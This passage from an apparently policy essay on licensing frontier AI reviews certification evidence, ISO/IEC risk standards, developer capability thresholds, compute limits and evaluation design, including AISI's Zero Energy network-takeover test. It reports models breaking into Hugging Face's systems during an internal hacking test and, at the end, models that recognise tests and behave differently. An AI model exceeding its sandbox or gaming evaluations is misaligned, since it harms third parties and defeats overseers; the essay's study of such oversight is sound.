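Research on the older quality and environmental standards is similarly mixed. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report that Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found slightly lower injury rates among those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also cite several works, including a systematic review of research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, for the view that organisations often adopt such standards to look legitimate without changing their practices much.

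The evidence for government inspections is better, because California chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. Random choice removes the selection problem, since careful firms are no more likely than careless ones to be inspected. Levine, Toffel and Johnson found that inspections reduced injuries with no detectable harm to company performance, according to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers. Two of the three also worked on the American certification study. The inspectors could enter a workplace and fine the company for an unguarded machine, so the result supports checks on actual hazards more than checks on management.

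Certification may well reduce ordinary accidents somewhat, at least where firms take it seriously, but a licensing authority would have trouble using that to decide on one applicant. Suppose ten in every 100 frontier models would be dangerous, and certification cut this by a fifth, the American figure for injuries. Eight in every 100 models from certified developers would still be dangerous, and the authority could not tell from the certificates which eight they were.

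Making certification compulsory would also make it less informative. In a voluntary scheme, a certificate can be a sign that a company is already careful, as in the American data. Once every applicant needs one, careless developers will get it too, and the authority can no longer use it to identify the careful ones. The only remaining benefit is whatever improvement certification itself causes, which is likely to be smallest in companies that never wanted it.

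None of these studies measured harm as severe as the harm a frontier licence is meant to prevent. Minor injuries happen often, so a factory can see whether its procedures work and adjust them. Catastrophes are rare, so an AI developer gets little of this feedback. It could become very good at preventing frequent, small failures without anyone learning whether it could prevent a catastrophe.

### Two failures after certification

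On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions from the American non-profit Social Accountability International. RINA based its decision on an inspection by a local firm. Many of the workers died because locked exits and barred windows trapped them inside.

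An inspector walking round the building could have seen the bars on the windows, and should also have been able to tell whether the factory had enough exits and whether workers could reach them. A single visit would not reliably reveal locked doors, because a manager who expects an auditor can unlock them for the day. No auditor could have foreseen the fire itself, which a Pakistani court in 2020 attributed to arsonists extorting money from the owners. But the arson does little to excuse issuing the certificate, because a factory needs working exits however a fire starts.

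SA8000 has requirements for workplace conditions, including health and safety, as well as for process, so the inspectors had grounds to refuse certification. Better criteria would not have helped much if the inspectors overlooked barred windows.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its auditors. For years it filled many of its breast implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone, and several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. EU law required an outside body to approve the company's quality system. PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. PIP's founder later admitted that staff hid the evidence before the visits. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing.

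PIP had prepared its documents to look right, so reading them could not have exposed the fraud, but other checks could have. An auditor who compared the company's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it sold would have noticed that the figures did not match. Inspectors might have found the drums of industrial silicone on a surprise visit, and a laboratory could have analysed an implant. TÜV Rheinland did none of these things. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that TÜV Rheinland had no general legal duty to do them, although it would have had to act on any evidence that the implants might not comply. French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

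In 2013, after the scandal, the European Commission recommended that such bodies make unannounced visits and test product samples. That brought the audits closer to American meat inspection, where officials do not have to rely on the plant's account of what is in the meat. The equivalent for a frontier licence would be access to the model itself at a time the authority chose. The authority would also want to compare records that would be hard for the developer to falsify consistently, such as its computing bills and its list of training runs.

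The Ali Enterprises and PIP disasters, which critics of certification often cite, are not examples of premise 2, because both companies had bad management systems that were certified anyway. Northgate had a different problem, since its certificate was accurate about management but did not cover the model. A licensing authority would have to guard against both problems. More rigorous auditing would help with a future case like PIP but would do little about one like Northgate.

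### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. Before asking how much assurance OpenAI's certificate provided, one has to establish that OpenAI had one at the time.

OpenAI probably did obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, an entry in an online tracker of companies' security credentials, recorded on 10 June 2026 that the company held it, citing OpenAI's trust portal. Another tracker, Efros, had found no such certification as of May, so OpenAI may have announced it in between. Neither tracker is a strong source, and OpenAI's own pages are inconsistent. Its security page displays the badge without naming a certifier or a date, while the introduction to its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO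 certificates but not this one. CEPA later counted OpenAI among the holders. A copy of the certificate with its date of issue would settle the question.

Even a valid certificate might not have covered the test. Schellman says its clients generally define the scope of their ISO certificates around customer-facing systems, because customers are usually the ones who ask for certification. OpenAI's description of its scope leaves unclear whether unreleased models are included.

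If the certificate was valid and covered the test, the break-in would confirm that a certified developer can have a serious incident, which hardly anyone doubted. It would not show that certification is useless, because nobody knows how many such incidents OpenAI would have had without it. If OpenAI had no certificate, the break-in would not be evidence that having one would have kept the models contained. With so few frontier developers and incidents, a comparison like the American injury study is not yet possible.

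### Quality assurance in nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice and decided to check both the organisation and the machine. Most reactors now running in the United States got their operating licences under rules that include Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The appendix dates from 1970 and contains 18 quality assurance criteria, on subjects such as design control, purchasing, testing, corrective action and audits. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would recognise much of it.

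The same body of rules sets technical limits. An applicant has to calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would become if the reactor lost its cooling water, and the result may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). An applicant with a result of 2,300°F fails even if its quality programme is flawless. If the result is 2,000°F but the applicant cannot show who checked the calculation, or whether the pumps it installed are the ones it assumed, the regulator has no reason to believe the result.

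This division of labour answers the objection to process requirements while keeping them. Quality assurance only has to make the technical evidence about the reactor trustworthy, because safety is judged separately, by comparing that evidence with a limit the applicant did not choose. A management-system certificate could similarly give a frontier AI licensing authority more confidence that a developer ran the tests it reported, on the model it plans to release, with qualified staff and complete records.

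The testing criterion in Appendix B requires written procedures that include the acceptance limits from the design documents, and those documents have to satisfy the regulator's technical rules. A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may also have acceptance limits in its procedures, but only ones it has set for itself.

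## Risk criteria and capability thresholds

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit for AI equivalent to the 2,200°F limit on reactor fuel tubes. Neither does ISO/IEC 23894, the joint committee's guidance on AI risk, which leaves the organisation taking the risk to set its own limit.

### From context to treatment

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), supplements ISO 31000, an older standard that covers every kind of risk in every kind of organisation. It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, adds comments on AI to some parts, and otherwise refers readers to the original. For example, it adds no comment on AI to three of the eight general principles. Both documents are only guidance, and ISO rules out using ISO 31000 for certification.

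Northgate, the fictional developer of a model that can help people make a biological weapon, would start by establishing the context for its risk assessment. Under ISO 31000, which ISO last revised in 2018, the company defines what it is assessing and for which decisions, then examines its external and internal circumstances. ISO/IEC 23894 adds AI laws, ethical guidelines, technical trends and public expectations to the factors to consider. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this step is difficult for general-purpose models, because the guidance assumes a system with an intended purpose and setting, and a general-purpose model has neither until somebody builds something with it. Northgate also chooses its risk criteria in this step.

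The next step is to identify risks. ISO suggests factors to consider, including threats and opportunities, signs of emerging risks, gaps in knowledge and the biases of the people doing the work. It does not list risks that every company must include, so Northgate's list will include biological weapons only if its staff add them.

In the analysis, Northgate works out how each risk could come about, how likely it is, how bad the consequences would be and how well the existing controls work. It may use numbers, words or both. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe. It leaves the choice of techniques to the company but says that a combination usually gives more insight.

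Northgate then compares the results with its criteria and may decide to do nothing further, consider ways to treat the risk, analyse it further, keep its existing controls or reconsider its objectives.

The options for treating a risk include abandoning the activity, removing the source of the risk, making the risk less likely, sharing it through insurance, increasing it to pursue an opportunity, and keeping it "by informed decision". ISO recommends further treatment for as long as the remaining risk is unacceptable, but Northgate's criteria determine what counts as unacceptable. If no treatment reduces the risk enough, ISO advises recording it and keeping it under review. This is sensible for ordinary risks such as an old warehouse roof, but for a model that helps people make weapons, the process can end with the danger documented but still present.

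### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO/IEC warn in a note to ISO/IEC 23894 that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), published as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is for committees that add safety provisions to standards. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The standard on risk management for medical devices uses much the same definition.

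The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hazard. Suppose Northgate's model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Suppose also that Northgate is worth $50 billion, that such an attack would bankrupt it, and that drug companies pay it $500 million a year for the model's skill in biology.

Under Guide 51, the hazard amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year (100,000 divided by 1,000). Income from drug companies does not reduce that figure, though it might matter later, when someone decides how much risk is tolerable.

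Under ISO 31000, the result depends on Northgate's objectives. If its objective is to make money, the expected loss is $50 million a year (a thousandth of $50 billion) against a gain of $500 million, so on balance the uncertainty looks like an opportunity. If the attack were a hundred times worse and killed ten million people, the expected deaths would rise to 10,000 a year, but Northgate's expected loss would stay at $50 million, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

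This is the least favourable reading of ISO 31000. Objectives do not have to be financial, and a company that had preventing mass deaths as an objective would reach much the same view of the hazard under either definition. ISO also recommends that companies consider their obligations and the views of people they affect, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to analyse consequences for society. The definition therefore allows a developer to consider harm to strangers, but lets the developer decide how much weight to give it.

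Guide 51 differs in two other ways that matter for a licence. It defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", rather than a company board's. It also ranks ways of reducing risk, with safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. Leaving virology papers out of the training data would count as safer design, while filtering the model's answers would count as a guard. Guide 51 notes that even well-designed guards can fail or be violated. ISO 31000 has no such ranking. Guide 51 would therefore be a better starting point for licensing criteria, except that it is written for people who draft standards, not for the companies that follow them.

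### Two developers, two states, one standard

ISO standards have organisations set their own risk criteria. Under ISO 31000, the organisation specifies the amount and type of risk it may take, relative to its objectives. In ISO/IEC 23894, the governing body defines the overall "risk appetite" and leaves the rest to managers. The criteria should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources. ISO lists matters to consider when setting them, such as how to measure likelihood and how to treat several risks in combination, but the list does not include a level of risk.

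Letting each organization set its own risk limit is right for most purposes. A start-up may reasonably accept a one-in-three chance of going bankrupt, but a pension fund may not, so no standards committee could write one limit for both. This approach becomes a problem when the people who accept a risk are not the ones it would harm.

Suppose a treaty makes ISO/IEC 23894 compulsory, so that each "should" in it becomes a condition for a licence. Eastmark and Westmark, two fictional parties to the treaty, adopt the standard word for word. Two developers apply for licences, Calder in Eastmark and Northgate in Westmark. Their models are equally good at guiding a novice through producing a dangerous virus. Each company estimates that releasing its model without safeguards would create a 1-in-500 chance each year of an attack killing more than 1,000 people.

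Calder's board accepts a risk of no more than one in 1,000, so Calder adds a filter. It estimates that the filter stops 60% of attempts, which lowers its risk estimate from one in 500 to one in 1,250, and it gets its licence. Northgate's board accepts a risk of up to one in 100 if a model is expected to bring large benefits for medicine. One in 500 is well within that limit, so Northgate releases its model with no filter and also gets its licence.

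Both authorities applied the same standard correctly, but one licensed two and a half times as much risk as the other. Eastmark gains little from Calder's caution, because a terrorist there can use Northgate's model instead.

Calder's strict limit could even prevent it from getting a licence. If its filter stopped only 40% of attempts, the remaining risk would be about one in 830, which is over that limit. An authority that held applicants to their own criteria would then have to refuse Calder's model, even though it was safer than the other developer's. Calder could avoid this by relaxing its limit, since ISO describes risk criteria as dynamic and expects organisations to amend them when necessary.

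Westmark might object that Northgate ignored the public's views, which ISO wants companies to consider. But Northgate could show that it had held a consultation and considered the replies, even if it rejected them.

The example is generous to both companies in assuming that they wrote down their criteria as numbers. A safety textbook, *Risk assessment process*, notes that boards and directors are sometimes unwilling to define criteria at all, for fear of being judged in hindsight for the harm they were willing to accept. Frontier developers have more reason than most to fear this. A board paper accepting a one in 500 chance of a massacre would be very damaging in court, so an authority should probably expect criteria that use words such as "low" and "medium" instead of numbers.

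### How developers use capability thresholds

The developers' own frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger set safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Its example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Northgate's and Calder's models would both cross that threshold, whatever their boards thought about the likelihood of an attack.

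Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version defined AI Safety Levels, each consisting of a level of capability and the safeguards it would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

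Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that the existing safeguards sufficed. The company could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, once it had put the next level of safeguards in place and assessed the model again. If those safeguards were not ready, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were.

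Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect that April opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and a chapter on Risk Reports, which includes external review. The AI Safety Levels have moved to an appendix. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi regards flexibility as the new text's fundamental design principle and complains that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

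OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two tiers for each type of risk, "high" and "critical". A model at the high level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needs them during development as well. Ziosi and colleagues report that OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's list is almost the same but omits "measurable", so a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure could fall under Meta's framework but not OpenAI's. Meta also ties its thresholds directly to decisions to stop development, withhold a model, or release it.

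A licensing authority would find much of this useful. Each framework concentrates on a few severe dangers, names an ability to look for, and specifies a consequence if the developer finds it. But the developer that wrote the threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic made large changes in February 2026 and a smaller one in May 2025, when it amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to more dangerous models, no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published that change and may have had good reasons for it, but a licence holder should not be able to change the conditions of its own licence.

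### What the standards and the frameworks lack

Ziosi and colleagues compared the five developers' frameworks, as they stood in 2025, with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards, and found gaps in both the frameworks and the standards.

The standards have no predefined list of frontier dangers and no capability thresholds. They also rarely include triggers, meaning early signs that require a developer to investigate further. Microsoft, by contrast, checks each model for leading indicators of dangerous abilities and assesses the model in more depth if it finds any. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in some detail but has nothing similar. Developers' frameworks also include stress tests by outsiders, channels for reporting serious incidents, and AI-specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release, more often than the standards do.

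The frameworks' first weakness is their thresholds. Most describe, in qualitative terms, a catastrophic scenario to avoid, and few explain why the threshold is set where it is. Anthropic, among the most open about this, explained that it had modelled its levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

More seriously, the frameworks rarely connect a threshold to the likelihood or severity of harm. A developer may find that its model has reached the fourth level for both CBRN weapons and automating AI research, but be unable to tell whether these are equally dangerous. It may also run several tests without having decided how to combine the results. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 would at least make it address these questions, because they recommend deciding in advance how to measure likelihood and consequences and how to keep the measurements consistent.

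The comparison does not cover ISO/IEC 42001 in any depth, and at least one of the five frameworks has since changed a great deal, but the main finding still looks right. The standards call for an assessment of how likely and how severe a harm would be but set no limits on either, while the frameworks set thresholds without relating them to likelihood or severity.

### One failure in a billion hours

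Aviation has a threshold that specifies both severity and likelihood. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failure conditions, those that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. An aircraft maker cannot change the definition or the limit to suit its own objectives.

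Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want something similar for AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. (Siméon Campos also worked on the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.) They distinguish the risk tolerance, which is the total risk that society will accept, from a threshold on some measurable sign of risk, such as a model's score on a task. Developers' frameworks tend to merge the two. A developer needs a step-by-step account of how harm could come about to derive the threshold from the tolerance.

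Each risk threshold is then paired with a minimum standard for safeguards. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the safeguards determines the third. To use Calder's and Northgate's figures, suppose the tolerance is one attack in 10,000 years and a model without safeguards would lead to one every 500 years. The safeguards then have to stop 95% of attacks, because the remaining 5% would amount to one in 10,000 years. If the next model is more capable and would lead to one attack every 100 years without safeguards, they have to stop 99%. A developer whose best safeguards stop 97% could release the first model but not the second. Campos and colleagues think developers have few effective safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice developers would often have to limit capability instead.

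The estimate of one in 500 is the weak part. Aircraft engineers can test a pump until it fails, and they have records of many millions of flights. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers can calculate that both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion. Nobody has a failure rate for terrorists, who also adapt when something stops them. Campos and colleagues propose surveying experts and anchoring their estimates in tests of the model, and they accept that for now severity may have to be described in words instead of numbers. As an example, they give a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is far higher than one in a billion, but it would prevent developers from each choosing their own percentage.

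### Should the standard or the law contain the limit?

There is a reasonable case for putting thresholds into a standard. ISO and IEC accept numerical limits in principle, and standards for electrical appliances, for example, limit leakage current. ISO/IEC Guide 51 tells drafting committees to decide who will assess the risk. A committee can assess it for specific, known hazards, as in a product standard that companies use to show they comply with the law, or it can leave the assessment to the standard's users. ISO/IEC 23894 leaves it to the users, but another committee could assess the risks of frontier models itself and set a threshold. All parties to a treaty would then have the same threshold, in technical language that specialists had agreed on.

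The case against including a threshold in a *general* standard is mostly practical. A limit on help with pathogens is irrelevant to the dentist with a booking chatbot, and a limit vague enough to suit the dentist would be too vague to be useful for Northgate. This objection does not apply to a separate standard for frontier models.

How much risk of mass death to accept is a political decision, and technical expertise doesn't qualify a standards committee to make it for other people. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Developers' employees can also sit on standards committees, and a committee that needs consensus would be under pressure to choose a threshold that no major developer was about to cross.

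Leaving the decision to the law is also difficult, because legislators may know little about AI and treaties are hard to amend. Existing laws have also left the decision open. California's SB 53, which GovAI says built on the developers' frameworks, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets each developer choose them. SB 53 would have treated Calder and Northgate much as the treaty did.

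On balance, the limit should be set in law, or in an annex that the parties to a treaty control, and the ISO texts allow this. The official risk management vocabulary, which IADC Lexicon's *Risk Criteria* reproduces from an ISO guide, lets organisations derive their criteria from laws as well as from their own objectives. A treaty could require applicants to follow ISO/IEC 23894 using the criteria in the treaty's annex. If the annex set the limit at one in 10,000, Calder and Northgate would both need safeguards that stop 95% of attacks.

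But Northgate could then change its estimate. It could decide that its model brings a one in 12,000 chance of an attack, not one in 500, and pass with no filter. A limit on risk stops the developer from choosing the criterion, but the developer still chooses the figure compared with it. This is a good reason for the annex to contain capability thresholds as well. An outside assessor with a suitable test can check whether a novice with the model can complete a given laboratory task, but cannot check the probability of an attack. The parties would still need to estimate likelihood to decide where to put the threshold, but they would do so once for all applicants, instead of leaving each applicant to make its own estimate.

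### Training compute as a substitute

A capability threshold is hard to apply when licensing development, because the authority must decide before the model exists, and nobody yet knows for certain what it will be able to do. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would take nearly four months to reach it.

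Compute has advantages as a criterion. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and two assessors with the same records should agree on the figure. The records are also hard to hide because computing on this scale needs large data centres. Compute does not measure danger, but the hope was that the most capable models would also take the most computing to train.

That hope now looks doubtful. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed this in a post on X, described in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and calls it bad news for proposed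 international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user rightly replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, a treaty that required a licence only for models above 10^26 operations would have missed several frontier models.

The parties could lower the threshold. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25 operations for its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. However, a lower threshold would cover more harmless models, and it would still become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If training an equally capable model took a third as much computing each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore keep models of that capability covered for only about two years.

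Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, because it reflects more efficient training methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in how much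 they could help someone working in a science laboratory.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models an authority should examine. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the higher category, and it lets the European Commission add models below that threshold on other evidence. A treaty could do the same, setting a compute threshold low enough to cover most frontier models and giving the authority power to add the rest. Whether a developer received a licence would then depend on the results of the assessors' tests.

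## Evaluation methods a licensing authority would need

A treaty that required "an evaluation for biological weapons" but left the method open would allow two states to reach opposite licensing decisions about the same model. Suppose Eastmark and Westmark both ask whether Northgate's model can guide a novice through producing a dangerous virus. Eastmark's assessors spend an afternoon with the version sold to the public, which refuses to help, and they report no danger. Westmark's assessors switch off the refusals, connect the model to scientific databases, work with it for a month and report a serious danger. Both teams did what their governments asked, but Eastmark grants the licence and Westmark refuses it.

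### What a test has to specify

Before a licence could depend on a test, the parties would have to settle at least seven things.

1. The task. "Biological weapons" is only a subject. A task would be, for example, that people with no laboratory training try to complete a named procedure on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, within a month and with listed equipment.
2. The effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. The result is then too low.
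3. Whether the safeguards are on. With safeguards off, a test measures what the model can do, which is what a capability threshold is about and also what a thief would get by stealing the model. With safeguards on, it measures what a member of the public can get. A licence to release a model would need both results.
4. The scoring. Testers have to know what counts as success, who judges it, and whether a half-finished attempt earns anything.
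5. The number of runs. If a model completes a task in one attempt out of ten, a single run will miss the danger 90% of the time. Twelve runs will all miss it 28% of the time, and 30 runs about 4% of the time.
6. The pass mark, meaning the result at which the authority refuses the licence or demands more safeguards. (The applicant does well here when its model does badly.)
7. Who runs the test, who pays them, and how much access to the model they get.

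ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 settle none of these, partly because they deal with how an organisation works rather than how an AI system behaves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controls, which check an organisation's processes, from tests, which measure a system's behaviour. It cites ISO/IEC 42001 for a control, a check that a company has defined and documented its oversight of AI. For red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, it cites an auditors' manual and a research paper instead. Another reason is that the committee largely developed both standards before general-purpose models emerged, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

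### The ISO/IEC testing standards

The joint committee has written separate documents on testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213, first published in 2022, covers how to measure the performance of models that sort things into categories. One such measure is recall. A spam filter that catches 90 of 100 spam messages has a recall of 90%. The document does not deal with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide someone through a laboratory procedure, which is not a sorting task.

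It could still be useful for checking safeguards, because a model that has to refuse some requests and answer others is sorting them. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so their actual chance could be higher or lower.

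ISO/IEC 24029 is about the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether a network keeps working when its inputs change, for example when snow covers part of a road sign. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview, and Part 2, from 2023, explains how to assess robustness using mathematical proof. Neither part covers dangerous capabilities, and a model that gave good instructions for making a virus however the user phrased the question would be very robust.

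The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing more broadly. ISO (2025) published Part 2, an overview, in November 2025 as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing or lack the support needed for a full standard. Part 2 applies an older series on software testing to AI, and its table of contents includes test processes, documentation, data quality and model testing. Users choose tests based on the risks they list themselves, which need not include dangerous capabilities.

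Part 3 is about verification and validation. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, describes it as an existing text that covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming for any kind of AI technology. Its status is less clear because the introduction to Part 2 lists it among the other parts of the series, but also lists Part 8, which was then a project only about two months old.

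Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, which covers benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI, comes closest to what a licensing authority would need. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a government press release, announced in April 2026 that Singapore had proposed it, but the proposal was older. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, gives June 2025 as the close of voting on it, and the German institute's entry, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, gives September 2025 as the start of the project. In mid-2026, ISO still listed Part 8 as a newly registered project, at one of the earliest stages.

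BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal for Part 8, names risks such as false answers, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data, and says that red teaming can also reveal potential for misuse. But it does not mention biological weapons, hacking or any other dangerous capability. The specification will be "qualitative, objective-driven" and will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. It will cover only systems that take text and return text. A committee might interpret this to include a model that works for hours on a computer network, but the proposal's examples are chatbots, summaries, recommendations and code.

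Of the seven requirements, Part 8 should help with scoring and perhaps with elicitation, but others will have to set the task, the number of runs and the pass mark.

### A real test: Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a much more specific test on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, without human help, took over Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the models to find.

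The models received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra achieved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

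The test conditions limit what these results show. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not reflect public use. The network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran software without the latest security updates. It also reports that AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not run well in the simulation.

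Other conditions made the test harder than real life. The models had no internet access, and their results might have improved with guidance from a human expert, better tools or a bigger budget. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

If another state were to accept this result for a licence, a standard would have to settle quite a lot that AISI decided for itself:

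| Requirement | What AISI did | What a standard would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Control of a research network with no planted route | The network's size, defences and software, the starting access, and whether anyone defends it |
| Effort | No human help, no internet, many hours per run | Minimum time, computing budget and tools |
| Safeguards | Off | A test with them off, and another on the version for release |
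| Scoring | Success or failure | The same end point, and any credit for partial progress |
| Runs | 12 for each Astra model | A minimum number, and how to count interrupted runs |
| Pass mark | None, because no licence depended on it | The number of successes that leads to refusal or more safeguards |
| Tester | A government institute with access before release | Competence, independence and a right of access |

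The time limit alone could reverse the outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a tester who stopped every run after five hours would have reported no successes. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. AISI accepts that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

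The choice of task matters just as much. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, gave GPT-6 Astra a different set of 226 problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). An authority that refused licences to models with a success rate above 50% would have refused GPT-6 Astra on AISI's test and passed it on Irregular's, although GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

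That agreement suggests a way for two states to compare different tests. Their authorities could run the same older models on both simulated networks, much as laboratories check their scales by weighing the same reference object. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed on both networks and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on both, the networks would be roughly equally difficult. This comparison would be crude, since AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its own earlier simulation, but it would be better than relying on another state's assurance. It would also avoid publishing the full design, which developers could use to train their models.

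A standard would also have to identify the exact model version. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier 32-step simulation in three out of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, luck alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time, but the newer version probably was better, because it also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. An authority that tested the first version and licensed the second would not know the capabilities of the version it had licensed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

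### Models that recognise a test

For several years until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The engineers could do this because they knew what the test looked like. A frontier model might do something similar without any engineer intending it, if it has learned in training to tell a test from ordinary use and respond differently. Tests often contain clues, such as a company network with no real users.

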